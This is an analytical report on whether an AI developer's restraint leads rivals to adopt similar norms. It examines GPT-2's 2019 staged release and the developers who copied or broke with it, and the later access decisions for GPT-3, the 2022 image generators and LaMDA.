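# Whether one AI developer's restraint sets norms that rivals adopt

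## The claim that restraint spreads, and how to test it

An AI developer shows restraint when it delays, withholds or limits something it could build, release or sell, or lets outsiders check it first. A developer might spend extra months testing a finished model, keep it from the public, refuse certain customers, or promise in advance to stop if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability. Often no law requires any of this, and the developer may lose time or sales while its competitors carry on. Only a few companies build models at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable of their time. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. If one of them withholds something, another can usually supply it.

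### "Someone else will build it"

The usual argument against holding back alone starts from the fact that several developers can build roughly the same system. If one of them stops, the others will go ahead, so the system and its dangers will arrive at about the same time anyway, and the developer that stopped will have given up money and influence for nothing. In a stronger version, restraint is harmful as well as useless, because a less careful developer takes the lead. An essay in Time disputes this version, in which a safer company's pause might leave the future to a more reckless one, perhaps in China.

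Politicians apply the argument to countries. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Companies make the same argument about their rivals. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's policy document, which argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition saying that competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone.

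Axios covered the petition under the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected. Taken literally, the comparison implies that restraint will not spread, because in a single round a rival's best response to restraint is to exploit it. Anyone who thinks restraint can spread has to believe that developers are playing a different game. Either one company's restraint changes what a rival stands to gain from its own choice, or the players meet repeatedly and can base their choices on what they saw the other do.

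### The first-mover reply and the race to the top

Call the claim that one developer's restraint changes what rivals do, and so is not wasted, the first-mover reply. A little arithmetic shows what its defenders have to establish. Suppose a safeguard prevents an amount of harm *b* when the first developer adopts it, and a further amount *B* when its rival does. Let *q*₀ be the chance that the rival adopts the safeguard if the first developer does not, and *q*₁ the chance if it does. The first developer's restraint is then worth

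*b* + (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *B*

to set against its cost. People who say that someone else will build it think that *b* is small, because users who want the unguarded product will get it from the rival, and that *q*₁ equals *q*₀. Defenders of the reply think that *q*₁ is appreciably higher. If the chance rises from 60 to 70 per cent, an observer will probably see the rival adopt the safeguard, yet the first developer can claim only a tenth of *B*.

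The best-known version of the reply comes from Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees and makes the Claude models. Explaining the third version of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "race to the top" as one in which companies are "incentivized to improve, rather than weaken, their models' safeguards". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest account. In it, Amodei says Anthropic's part is to prove by its own conduct that a company can work responsibly, and then to use "market-like forces" to bring the rest of the industry along. He denies that "race to the top" means a sprint to finish a safe system before a rival finishes a dangerous one.

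Anthropic accepts much of the argument it is answering. In a statement that Lawfare quotes, the company reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier". Amodei calls a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable, in part because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He also admits a tension, which is that a company does more to raise its rivals' standards when it leads them, but leading also speeds up the field. He thinks a company that is behind can still have some of this influence. The claim that restraint spreads therefore concerns restraint that lets a developer stay near the front, and it offers little support for stopping altogether.

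Speeding up AI development counts against the benefits of restraint. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), argued that Anthropic draws others into two races at once, one towards superintelligence and one towards safety, and that this is a bad trade if the safety standard at the "top" is too low.

*Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a different objection. It accepts that competition produces some safety improvements, but argues that pressure to be safer doesn't guarantee that nobody acts unsafely. This leaves an "adoption problem": getting every relevant developer to adopt practices that are safe enough. How much this matters depends on the harm. If the danger is fraud, for example, and each careless company adds to it, then persuading three companies out of five removes a good part of it. But if a single careless system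 could do catastrophic damage, the danger remains until every company adopts the safeguard. The essay proposes combining the race with legal minimum standards, and concedes that Anthropic has apparently never claimed the race would suffice.

### How restraint could reach a rival

Amodei's most concrete evidence comes from hiring. When recruits accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates say this, and that reputation with customers or in the media sometimes works in a similar way. Amodei has a stake in the claim, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a motive to praise what Anthropic is proud of, so rivals may overestimate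 how much recruits care. That mistake can still change a rival's policy, though presumably only until the rival discovers it.

Customers can reward restraint too. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) suggested that a company that puts competitive power ahead of safety may not win with consumers. But customers press hardest on faults they notice, such as unreliability, which companies hurry to fix. They are much less likely to notice whether a model would help a stranger make a pathogen, and they may see the safeguard against that mainly as a nuisance when it blocks a harmless question. Customer demand therefore probably does little to spread precautions against rare catastrophes.

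A third route needs no pressure. Once a developer has written a testing procedure or published a technical safeguard, a rival can adopt it for less than it would cost to invent one. Anthropic intends this, and introduces its policy by saying that it wants the governance of AI risk to be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". A company can also use such a template when a government or a large client suddenly asks what precautions it takes.

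Finally, lawmakers can turn one company's practice into a rule for all. Anthropic hoped that policies like its own would become voluntary industry standards or inform legislation, and a practice already in use gives legislators some evidence that companies can comply. Legislation is the only route that can influence a developer that doesn't care about its reputation among recruits or customers, so it addresses the adoption problem most directly. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which has long warned against leaving AI unregulated, told Axios that the companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has advocated regulation throughout, even when critics accused it of trying to capture the regulators.

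### Why a copy may be hollow

An easily copied policy can also be copied badly with little effort. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained how this happens without anyone intending fraud. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, programmes, written goals and policies) from its day-to-day work. They argued that organisations adopt much of their formal structure because the public, the professions or the courts expect a proper organisation to have it. This structure brings legitimacy and resources whether or not it improves the work, and an organisation without it risks looking negligent.

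An organisation that follows the adopted rules to the letter then loses efficiency, but it would lose legitimacy if it dropped them. Meyer and Rowan observed that organisations commonly keep the formal structure but loosen its connection with practice, which they called decoupling. Goals become vague. Hospitals, for example, promise to treat patients, which is easier to show than curing them. Data on results disappear from view, and inspection becomes a formality. Organisations in the same industry end up with similar policies on paper but very different practices. Meyer and Rowan still saw some value in such policies, since people who commit themselves in public may work hard behind the scenes to make things work, but an outsider cannot tell from the policy whether they do.

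They expected decoupling most where outsiders find the product hard to judge, and the safety of an AI model is very hard to judge. Anthropic reported in 2026 that in some cases it could not say with confidence whether its models had passed the danger levels it had defined, because the science of testing was too immature. If the developer is unsure, a rival or a journalist has little chance of noticing that its practice doesn't match its policy.

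### Five tests

So when a rival adopts a similar policy, the first developer may not have caused it, and the policy may have no effect. Five tests address these doubts.

*Attribution* is the question of whether the rival acted because of the first developer. The main alternative is a common cause, an outside event or pressure that leads several developers to act alike without one copying another. A scandal, a pending law or an alarming discovery about what models can do may reach all of them within weeks. In the arithmetic above, a common cause raises *q*₀ along with *q*₁. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said that after Anthropic published its first safety policy the other companies "all followed suit" within months, and that Anthropic often causes others to follow. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, objects that similar policies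 at rival companies don't prove this, because shared regulatory pressure could also explain them. The order of events fits both explanations. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, records a similar confusion in the study of organisations, where many researchers treated similarity among organisations as a cause of the spread of practices, when it is a possible result. Borrowed wording, testimony from the rival's own staff and the behaviour of developers whom the outside pressure never reached are all better evidence than dates.

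The test of *content* is whether a policy states a condition and the action it requires. Anthropic calls this an if-then commitment. For example, if a model exceeds a stated level of ability in the biology needed for weapons, the company must put stricter safeguards in place. A copy passes if a reader can tell which findings would require which actions from the developer, so a promise to take risks seriously is not enough.

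The third test, *cost*, is whether a commitment ever changed a decision, since even a precise promise may not have done so. A binding constraint is a commitment that makes a developer do something costly that it would not otherwise have done. A delay caused by a shortage of computer chips does not count, even if the company credits its safety policy. A rule that no model has yet triggered does not count either, though it may bind later. Motives are hard to judge from outside. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but adds that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

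*Verification* means that outsiders can check a developer's restraint. Meyer and Rowan predicted that organisations which depend on appearances will try to minimise inspection, so a developer that invites inspection gives some evidence of good faith. Checking also affects whether a copied practice can become a norm. Developers follow a norm partly because they expect others to follow it and to object to breaches, and others can object only to breaches they can detect. For this reason Amodei, in his proposals of late 2026, treated placing outside evaluators inside the companies as the key to verifying any agreement on pace.

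The test of *durability* is whether the practice survived a rival's defection or a change in politics. A contributor to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, quotes an earlier warning that responsible companies may end up keeping their if-then commitments while irresponsible ones rush forward. The companies that still comply then face pressure to give way. Companies can also imitate a rival that relaxes its restraint. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, the research organisation GovAI worried, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

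An invented case illustrates the tests. In January a developer called Alder publishes a policy under which every new model must attempt twenty simulated break-ins at a power company. If a model completes ten, Alder will not release it until its safeguards block them all. In March criminals use another company's AI system to shut down a hospital, and a minister writes to all developers asking what precautions they take. In May Alder's rival, Birch, publishes a policy that lists the same twenty break-ins and repeats a misprint from Alder's description of the ninth.

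The misprint proves that Birch copied Alder's policy. But Birch's minutes show that its board rejected the idea in February, when Alder's policy was already public, and ordered a policy two days after the minister's letter. The letter made Birch act and Alder supplied the text, so Alder gets partial credit on attribution. Birch's wording was also weaker. Where Alder wrote "ten" and "not release", Birch wrote that "strong results" would lead it to "consider further measures". In August each company had a model that completed twelve break-ins. Alder held its model back for seven weeks and lost a contract to Birch, which released on schedule. An outside assessor had repeated Alder's tests, while Birch announced only that it had run its own. The next spring a third developer released an equally capable model with no tests at all, and Birch withdrew its policy within the month.

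For most of a year, a count of policies would have shown two instead of one, even though Birch's copy never changed what Birch did. If the minister had made Alder's limit of ten a condition of sale, Birch would also have had to hold back its model, and Alder's restraint would have spread to a company whose board had voted against it.

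## GPT-2's staged release in 2019 and the developers who copied it

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short passage for several paragraphs and stay more or less on topic. OpenAI was then a research laboratory with no product on sale. It published a paper about the model but released only a small version at first, then larger ones over the next nine months. During that time, several other developers held back models of their own, and some wrote that they were following OpenAI.

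### What OpenAI withheld, and why

GPT-2 is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters or weights, that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, about thirteen times as many as its predecessor. Given two sentences about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it invented a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz and described his expedition. Users often needed several tries to get output this good. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back, and anyone with a copy can run the model or retrain it for another purpose.

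OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, listed fake news, impersonating people by email and automated abuse on social media as malicious uses.

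Shevlane gives the fullest account of the decision in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on three attempts to control how AI researchers share their work. GPT-2 was the earliest of the three. Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the research community between 2019 and 2021. A senior member of OpenAI, whom he calls Cameron, recalled sitting in an airport generating false stories about Theresa May and Brexit and realising how good the model had become. People had told Cameron not to release it before the American elections of November 2018. But Cameron also called the decision symbolic. He expected caution over publishing to matter a great deal in five years, and he wanted the field to start practising while the stakes were low.

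Competition affected the timing. In January 2019 researchers at Google mentioned that a related system might be used to write long, realistic articles. Cameron and his colleagues assumed that Google would not try an unusual release, and they wanted to speak first. OpenAI therefore set out to create a norm, so GPT-2 is a fair test of the first-mover reply.

In February OpenAI said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it called the strategy staged release, which means publishing a model in steps, with time between them to look for harm. OpenAI's steps were progressively larger versions of GPT-2.

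| 2019 | Version released | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions and a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a model legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | The updated report and a stronger detector |

### The search for misuse

Between stages of the release, OpenAI staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They also talked to security experts and to defence and intelligence officials. Solaiman and colleagues reported that they saw people discussing misuse but found no direct misuse in public forums. They attributed the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the February announcement. The people involved showed little technical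 understanding, and although some talked about spam and phishing, OpenAI found no code or documentation suggesting that anyone was building tools for either.

Four research groups studied the larger versions before their public release. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University selected the most readable news stories the model had written and showed them to people. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time, and those from the two larger versions around 75 per cent, close to the figure for real New York Times articles. A later test without hand-picking found a smaller gap between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones, so the final increase in size probably added less danger than the one before it. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained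 GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could then produce ideologically consistent text.

By November OpenAI had a detector that recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 with about 95 per cent accuracy, but in August it had estimated that a working system would probably need 99.9 per cent or better. If a detector wrongly flags 5 per cent of human writing, it will mislabel 50,000 posts a day on a site with a million human-written posts a day.

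This is decent evidence that amateurs did not rush to misuse GPT-2, but much weaker evidence about governments and organised criminals. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that the staff could not observe these groups, and added that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. The forums also could not show what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February, because the largest version was unavailable for most of the period.

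### Developers who waited

Hugging Face, which then made a conversational AI product, trained its own version of GPT-2 soon after the announcement. Although the company was strongly committed to open research, it wrote in May that it was "aligning" itself with OpenAI and would release no larger model until OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that publishing first would have been unfair because Hugging Face had borrowed so much, and that the company expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway.

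AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, followed OpenAI's release policy with its own text generator, HAIM, and by August had released only a 345-million-parameter version. Its staff thought that people were exaggerating the risk of fake news and doubted that anyone could suppress the technology, but they complied out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the problem.

The most ambitious response came from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. In about two months, Rowan Zellers and his colleagues built Grover, a family of models like GPT-2 but designed to write false news. A user supplied a headline and a web address, and Grover wrote a matching article. In their tests, people trusted Grover's propaganda more than human-written propaganda. In late May the team published the smaller versions and withheld the largest from the general public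 until September.

Zellers copied a practice he thought was mistaken. He told Shevlane that the greatest danger was not releasing such models, because researchers would then have no defence when an adversary built one. He held back the largest Grover partly because other researchers considered it dangerous and immediate release might "rub people the wrong way". He was also less restrictive than OpenAI. His team published the training code, and he sent the largest model to researchers who emailed him, after searching for their names on Google. Model size may also have been the wrong basis for matching OpenAI's release, since Grover was better than GPT-2 at writing fake news.

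In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He distrusted authority and at first assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team, spoke to him within a day and described how propagandists might use the model. Leahy accepted Clark's point about harm but still leaned towards publishing.

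Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very capable AI safe. Shlegeris told him that releasing this particular model would do little direct damage, but that researchers needed to be able to delay a release over safety concerns without a rival immediately undercutting them, because future systems might be far more dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once. He did not want to become famous as the first person to break the norm, and he never published the model. He gave up less than he had believed, because his copy turned out to be much worse than the original.

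NVIDIA, whose chips many companies use to train AI, is a doubtful member of this group. In August its researchers described Megatron-LM, a language model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of GPT-2. They published the training code but withheld the weights. Cameron told Shevlane that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI's warnings, but Cameron worked for OpenAI, and Shevlane cites no such explanation from NVIDIA. The company also had a simpler reason to publish only the code, which helps customers train large models on its chips, whereas the weights would let them skip that training.

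### The copies that ended the wait

In its August update, OpenAI reported that it had spoken since February with "more than five groups who have replicated GPT-2". Nobody had yet published a full-size model, and the company concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". Two days later, Vanya Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, graduate students at Brown University, published a full-size model without withholding anything. On standard tests of word prediction, it was generally slightly worse than OpenAI's largest version and better than its second largest.

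Cohen and Gokaslan had safety in mind. They presented their work as a test of whether staged release could stop an attacker, and argued that it could not. They used about $500,000 of computing time that Google gave them for free. Gokaslan said most of it was wasted, and thought a patient person could do the job for under $10,000.

In September Salesforce, a business software company, released CTRL in full. The model had 1.6 billion parameters and built-in controls over style and subject, so a user could, for instance, ask for text in the manner of a Reddit forum devoted to conspiracy theories. The researchers discussed the ethics at length and argued that publication would help others reproduce their results and build defences. They also rejected the idea that scientists could govern misuse through self-imposed moratoriums. The Grover team released its largest model the same month, reasoning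 that it could do little harm now that similar models were available.

Shevlane describes Google's cloud business helping with all of these projects except Hugging Face's, AI21's and NVIDIA's. Leahy had almost given up for lack of computing power when a Google team offered him more, worth about $43,000 by his estimate. Gokaslan explained that Google wanted researchers to publish large models trained on its chips so that others would pay to use the chips. The same Google team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. Google, as a hardware supplier, was therefore subsidising people who might publish their models while some developers were holding theirs back.

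OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision, alongside the reassuring evidence on misuse. Shevlane estimates that without staged release, a malicious person could have downloaded a comparable model about four to seven months earlier.

### Objections to staged release

Many machine-learning researchers took the February announcement for a publicity stunt. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recorded their complaints about hype alongside a mostly warm reception among AI policy specialists. OpenAI had briefed journalists beforehand, and some scientists resented that reporters had tried the model before they could. Others didn't think the model was special enough to withhold. One joked on Twitter that it was now dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test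 by 0.8 points.

Shevlane explains why this suspicion is hard to escape. A laboratory that warns about a new ability also claims to have created something new, and academics compete for that kind of credit. Members of OpenAI's policy team answered that researchers could not solve misuse on their own, so the warning also had to reach governments and the public. That is a good reason to tell journalists about the risk, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-2 was risky enough to justify the alarm.

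The objection about open science mattered more in practice. Outsiders who wanted to study the larger versions needed OpenAI's permission, and only four partner groups had it by August. Under the standard agreement, they reported to OpenAI every four weeks and submitted their papers for a safety review before publication. Zellers's colleagues applied for access and found the terms too narrow for their research, so they built Grover. The Brown students also wanted to study GPT-2, failed to get access and made their own version. Restricting access thus encouraged replications, which made the restriction less effective. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly because auditors may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

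OpenAI disputed the claim that publishing large models is the best defence against them. The Grover team had found that its largest generator was also good at recognising articles written by Grover, and took this as an argument for release. Solaiman and colleagues found that a detector built on RoBERTa, which does not generate text in the ordinary way, outperformed one built on a GPT-2 model of equal capacity, so defenders might not need the attacker's model. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that release had benefits but pointed out that it also enabled misuse.

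The objection most relevant to rivalry was that withholding GPT-2 was futile. A professor at New York University told the press that one person with enough computing power could reproduce it in a month or two. OpenAI had acknowledged from the start that others could do this, and claimed only that staged release would limit how many did so early on and allow time for discussion. By November it accepted that secrecy would not work for long, because motivated people could rebuild the model from what it had already published. The critics were right that staged release could not prevent others from obtaining GPT-2's capabilities, but a good copy took somewhat longer to appear than they had predicted.

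### Why researchers accepted or refused the practice

Shevlane's interviews suggest that few people who followed OpenAI's example did so because it had convinced them that GPT-2 was dangerous. Hugging Face cited fairness, AI21 cited respect, and Zellers cited his colleagues' feelings. Leahy was thinking about future models. Cameron believed that OpenAI had changed the incentives by drawing so much attention to misuse that companies now feared the publicity. The interviews cannot establish how common each motive was across the field, but they show that a developer can follow a norm while disagreeing with the reasoning behind it.

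Companies could withhold models more easily than universities could. They could review a paper before publication and order its authors not to release a model, and they employed policy and public-relations staff who worried about what was released. Universities had little power to stop their researchers from publishing. The field was also scattered, with nearly 500 organisations contributing papers to one large conference in 2020, and researchers built their careers on publishing.

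Researchers who rejected staged release often thought that responsibility lay with others. Some regarded a model as knowledge, and knowledge as good for society on the whole. Others held that scientists should explain the risks and leave governments to prevent misuse. A doctoral student in Canada told Shevlane that he expected his own work to be harmful but carried on because "if I don't do it, someone else would." This is the argument against a single developer holding back, and he made it even though he had no investors or customers to satisfy.

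The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and campaigning groups, responded to the dispute by trying to establish shared practices. In March 2019 it held a dinner with OpenAI at which researchers and managers debated whether companies' reviews of papers should include a check for malicious uses. They did not agree, but one guest, who had designed the review process at a major laboratory, left keen to look into adding such a check. In June the Partnership and OpenAI began a project on publication norms, and the Partnership's staff drew up questions for authors to consider before publishing. The staff suggested, for example, that authors imagine regretting the release a year later and say why.

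Salesforce used these questions before it released CTRL. Solaiman and colleagues counted this among the early trials of processes based on the Partnership's work. Shevlane looked more closely and was unimpressed. Salesforce's researchers answered the questions privately with an in-house ethics team and told him that the answers were confidential. The Partnership's staff had to sign non-disclosure agreements and never recommended release. They also worried that a draft of the CTRL paper did not make clear that Salesforce had consulted only them and not the Partnership's member organisations. This looks like the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

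### The five tests applied to 2019

The GPT-2 case is strong evidence that OpenAI's example led other developers to hold back. AI21 waited even though it thought the fear of online disinformation was overblown. That fear had been growing since the 2016 American election and could have made several developers cautious at once, but it cannot explain AI21's decision. In the first-mover reply's calculation, AI21's chance of holding back without OpenAI's example was close to zero. Leahy's reversal is similarly clear, since he had already announced that he would release his model. The evidence on NVIDIA is thin, and other cases from the same year may have nothing to do with OpenAI. Facebook, for example, withheld a poker-playing program that July, reportedly because people could have used it to cheat online.

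Under the rule it copied, Hugging Face would publish nothing larger than OpenAI had published. The rule was clear, but it depended on OpenAI's release schedule and included no measure of danger. OpenAI had no fixed threshold either. In August 2019, it planned to release the largest version within a few months. It said a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might change that plan, but did not specify how much misuse would be enough.

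Developers also gave up little by waiting. Hugging Face and AI21 lost some attention for a few months, and Zellers could still publish his paper and share his model with other researchers. The commitments did delay releases, so they constrained developers a little, but nobody is known to have lost a customer over them. The benefit may have been small as well, because if few people wanted to misuse GPT-2, as OpenAI's monitoring suggests, then persuading a rival to withhold a similar model prevented little harm. The case shows that restraint can spread when developers give up little, but it is almost no evidence of what a developer with a valuable product to sell would do.

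Anyone could check whether a developer had put its weights online, but it was much harder to learn who had trained a model and kept it private. Solaiman and colleagues were largely unable to find out how far other groups had got with their replications. They recommended better communication between laboratories, because the effect of one laboratory's decision to publish often depends on what others decide.

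The practice did not last. Cohen and Gokaslan gave the public its first full-sized model without needing anyone's agreement, and within weeks the Grover team cited the availability of such models as a reason to release its own. OpenAI released its full model in November. Hugging Face had promised to wait only for OpenAI, so its commitment expired that month.

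## Models held back from 2020 to 2022 and the releases that ended the practice

OpenAI offered its next language model, GPT-3, through an application programming interface (API) instead of repeating staged release. It described the model in a paper in May 2020 and opened the API in June, which let other companies' software send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI kept the weights on its own computers, so it could let many people use the model, and charge them for it, without anyone outside the company being able to copy it.

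### GPT-3's paid interface

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to its models through an API instead of publishing them. Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work, and few organisations could have run such large models anyway. The third reason was misuse, which had been the main concern with GPT-2. OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the model, but it could never recall published weights. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that the company was now selling the kind of system it had once withheld.

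OpenAI did restrict access. It began with a private beta, and before a customer's application could go live, staff asked how risky it was, who would use it and how freely those people could generate text. An application that produced large amounts of text from any prompt was harder to approve than one with a narrow purpose and a human checking the output. OpenAI also promised to end access for anyone who used the model for spam, harassment or disguised political campaigning.

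But a company with no interest in safety would also have kept the weights, because it can't easily charge for something that anyone can download. Keeping them therefore doesn't demonstrate restraint. Turning away a paying customer is better evidence, because the company gives up revenue. OpenAI's later explanations also mixed commercial and safety motives. Its 2023 report on GPT-4, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) quotes, withheld the model's size and training method because of "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

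In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) charted the prominent models of the previous five years and found that developers closed or limited access to language models more often after GPT-2's staged release. Models with fewer than six billion parameters mostly stayed more open, while large companies tended to close their more powerful models. Over the same period, language models became expensive to build and possible to sell, which would have led developers to close many of them even without OpenAI's example. A defender of the first-mover reply therefore can't simply attribute the trend to that example.

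### EleutherAI's open replacements

In 2019 Connor Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2 so as not to undercut OpenAI. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It began as a chat server for volunteers who wanted to rebuild GPT-3 in the open. The group released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and was for a time the largest open-source language model.

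EleutherAI did not defer to OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 behind an interface. In a post defending its plans, the group argued that large companies lose almost nothing by putting a model behind a commercial interface and claiming credit for safety, while researchers need the weights to study how such models work. It still wrote that it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do.

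The post's main argument was that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 came from the paper, which showed that well-funded groups could build their own model by scaling up a simple design. The post also assumed that the most dangerous 1 per cent of actors would cause more than 99 per cent of the harm, so keeping the weights from everyone else would prevent very little of it.

The argument depends mostly on that assumption, as a later mathematical model shows. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) assumes that each group finds a substitute for a withheld model at a constant rate λ per year. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is then e^(−λ*t*), which is also the share of the model's usefulness that immediate release would add for that group at that date. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After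 one year, release would add 39 per cent of the model's usefulness for the attackers and 50 per cent for the defenders, which favours EleutherAI's side. But a casual fraudster who would never build or steal a substitute has a rate near zero, and so gains nearly all of the model's usefulness from release. If such people do much of the harm, withholding still works, at least until somebody else publishes a similar model.

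### The joint principles of 2022

On 2 June 2022 OpenAI issued deployment principles with AI21 Labs and Cohere, a Canadian company that also sold language models. AI21, which had followed OpenAI's release policy in 2019, helped write the principles. The three companies said they hoped other providers would learn from the principles and adopt them.

OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) recommends that providers prohibit harmful uses and build systems to enforce the prohibition, such as filters, limits on how fast a customer can generate text, and approval of applications before launch. Providers should also evaluate their models, document the weaknesses, publish what they learn about misuse, and treat the workers who review outputs with respect. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic provided statements of support. Percy Liang of Stanford University welcomed the principles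 as a first step but wanted academics and civil society to have more say in developing the norms.

The principles did not oblige developers to delay a release. They specified no finding that would stop one and no period for outside study, so they fail the test of content. OpenAI's practice had also changed since 2019. A company could carry out most of the measures while continuing to sell access, so Google and Microsoft gave up very little by endorsing them.

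### Four image generators in 2022

Text-to-image generators produce images from written descriptions. Four developers had good ones within a few months of each other in 2022, and they made different choices about access.

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022 (Kahn, 2022, *Move over, Photoshop*). It first gave access to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, then admitted about 1,000 people a week. Google announced Imagen on 23 May, and in Google's own tests human raters preferred Imagen's pictures to DALL-E 2's. Google released neither the code nor a public demonstration. The *Google Research's Imagen* page gives the risk of misuse and the training data as the main reasons. Some of the data came from LAION-400M, a collection of web images and captions that contained pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

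Midjourney, a small company, opened its generator to the public in July. Stability AI, a London start-up, went much further and released the weights of Stable Diffusion to everyone. According to ActuIA, it announced on 10 August that about 1,000 researchers would get the model, and the public release followed twelve days later, on 22 August. LAION, whose data had troubled Google, was one of Stability AI's collaborators. The model needed less than 7 gigabytes of graphics memory, so people could run it at home. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes a filter that was on by default but that users could "readily" adjust.

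OpenAI removed DALL-E's waiting list on 28 September, five weeks after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI credited stronger filters and lessons from real use, and mentioned no competitor. The omission is weak evidence against pressure from Stability AI, because companies seldom announce that a rival forced a decision.

The plan OpenAI published in July is better evidence. On 20 July, OpenAI introduced prices and said it would invite a million people from the waiting list over the coming weeks (*DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). It was therefore already expanding access on a large scale a month before Stable Diffusion's public release. Midjourney had also opened in July, so even if competition hurried OpenAI, Stability AI was only part of it. Romero (2022), in *What You May Have Missed #3*, told his readers that most of them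 already had access to DALL-E or were using one of its rivals. The rivals probably shortened a wait that OpenAI was already ending, but the dates don't establish by how much.

By then the waiting list was protecting very few people, because anyone still on it could download Stable Diffusion. OpenAI kept other restrictions on DALL-E, such as blocking attempts to depict public figures, and in July it was also rejecting uploaded pictures of realistic faces. These restrictions could still stop abuse of DALL-E itself, though a determined abuser could use another model.

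### Google's LaMDA and Anthropic's first Claude

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. It published research on LaMDA but kept the model itself from the public, apart from a tightly limited test application in August 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two of the engineers behind Google's chatbot work, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a release. Executives refused, citing the company's standards on safety and fairness, and the two left to found the chatbot company Character.AI.

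Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it had prioritized using Claude for safety research over deploying it, and that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot open to anyone. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, defended his company's caution at a staff meeting that December, saying a wrong answer would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot running on a smaller version of LaMDA, and in March it began opening Bard to the public. Google had held LaMDA back for eighteen months before ChatGPT's launch and then released a version of it within four months, though it may have improved the model in the meantime.

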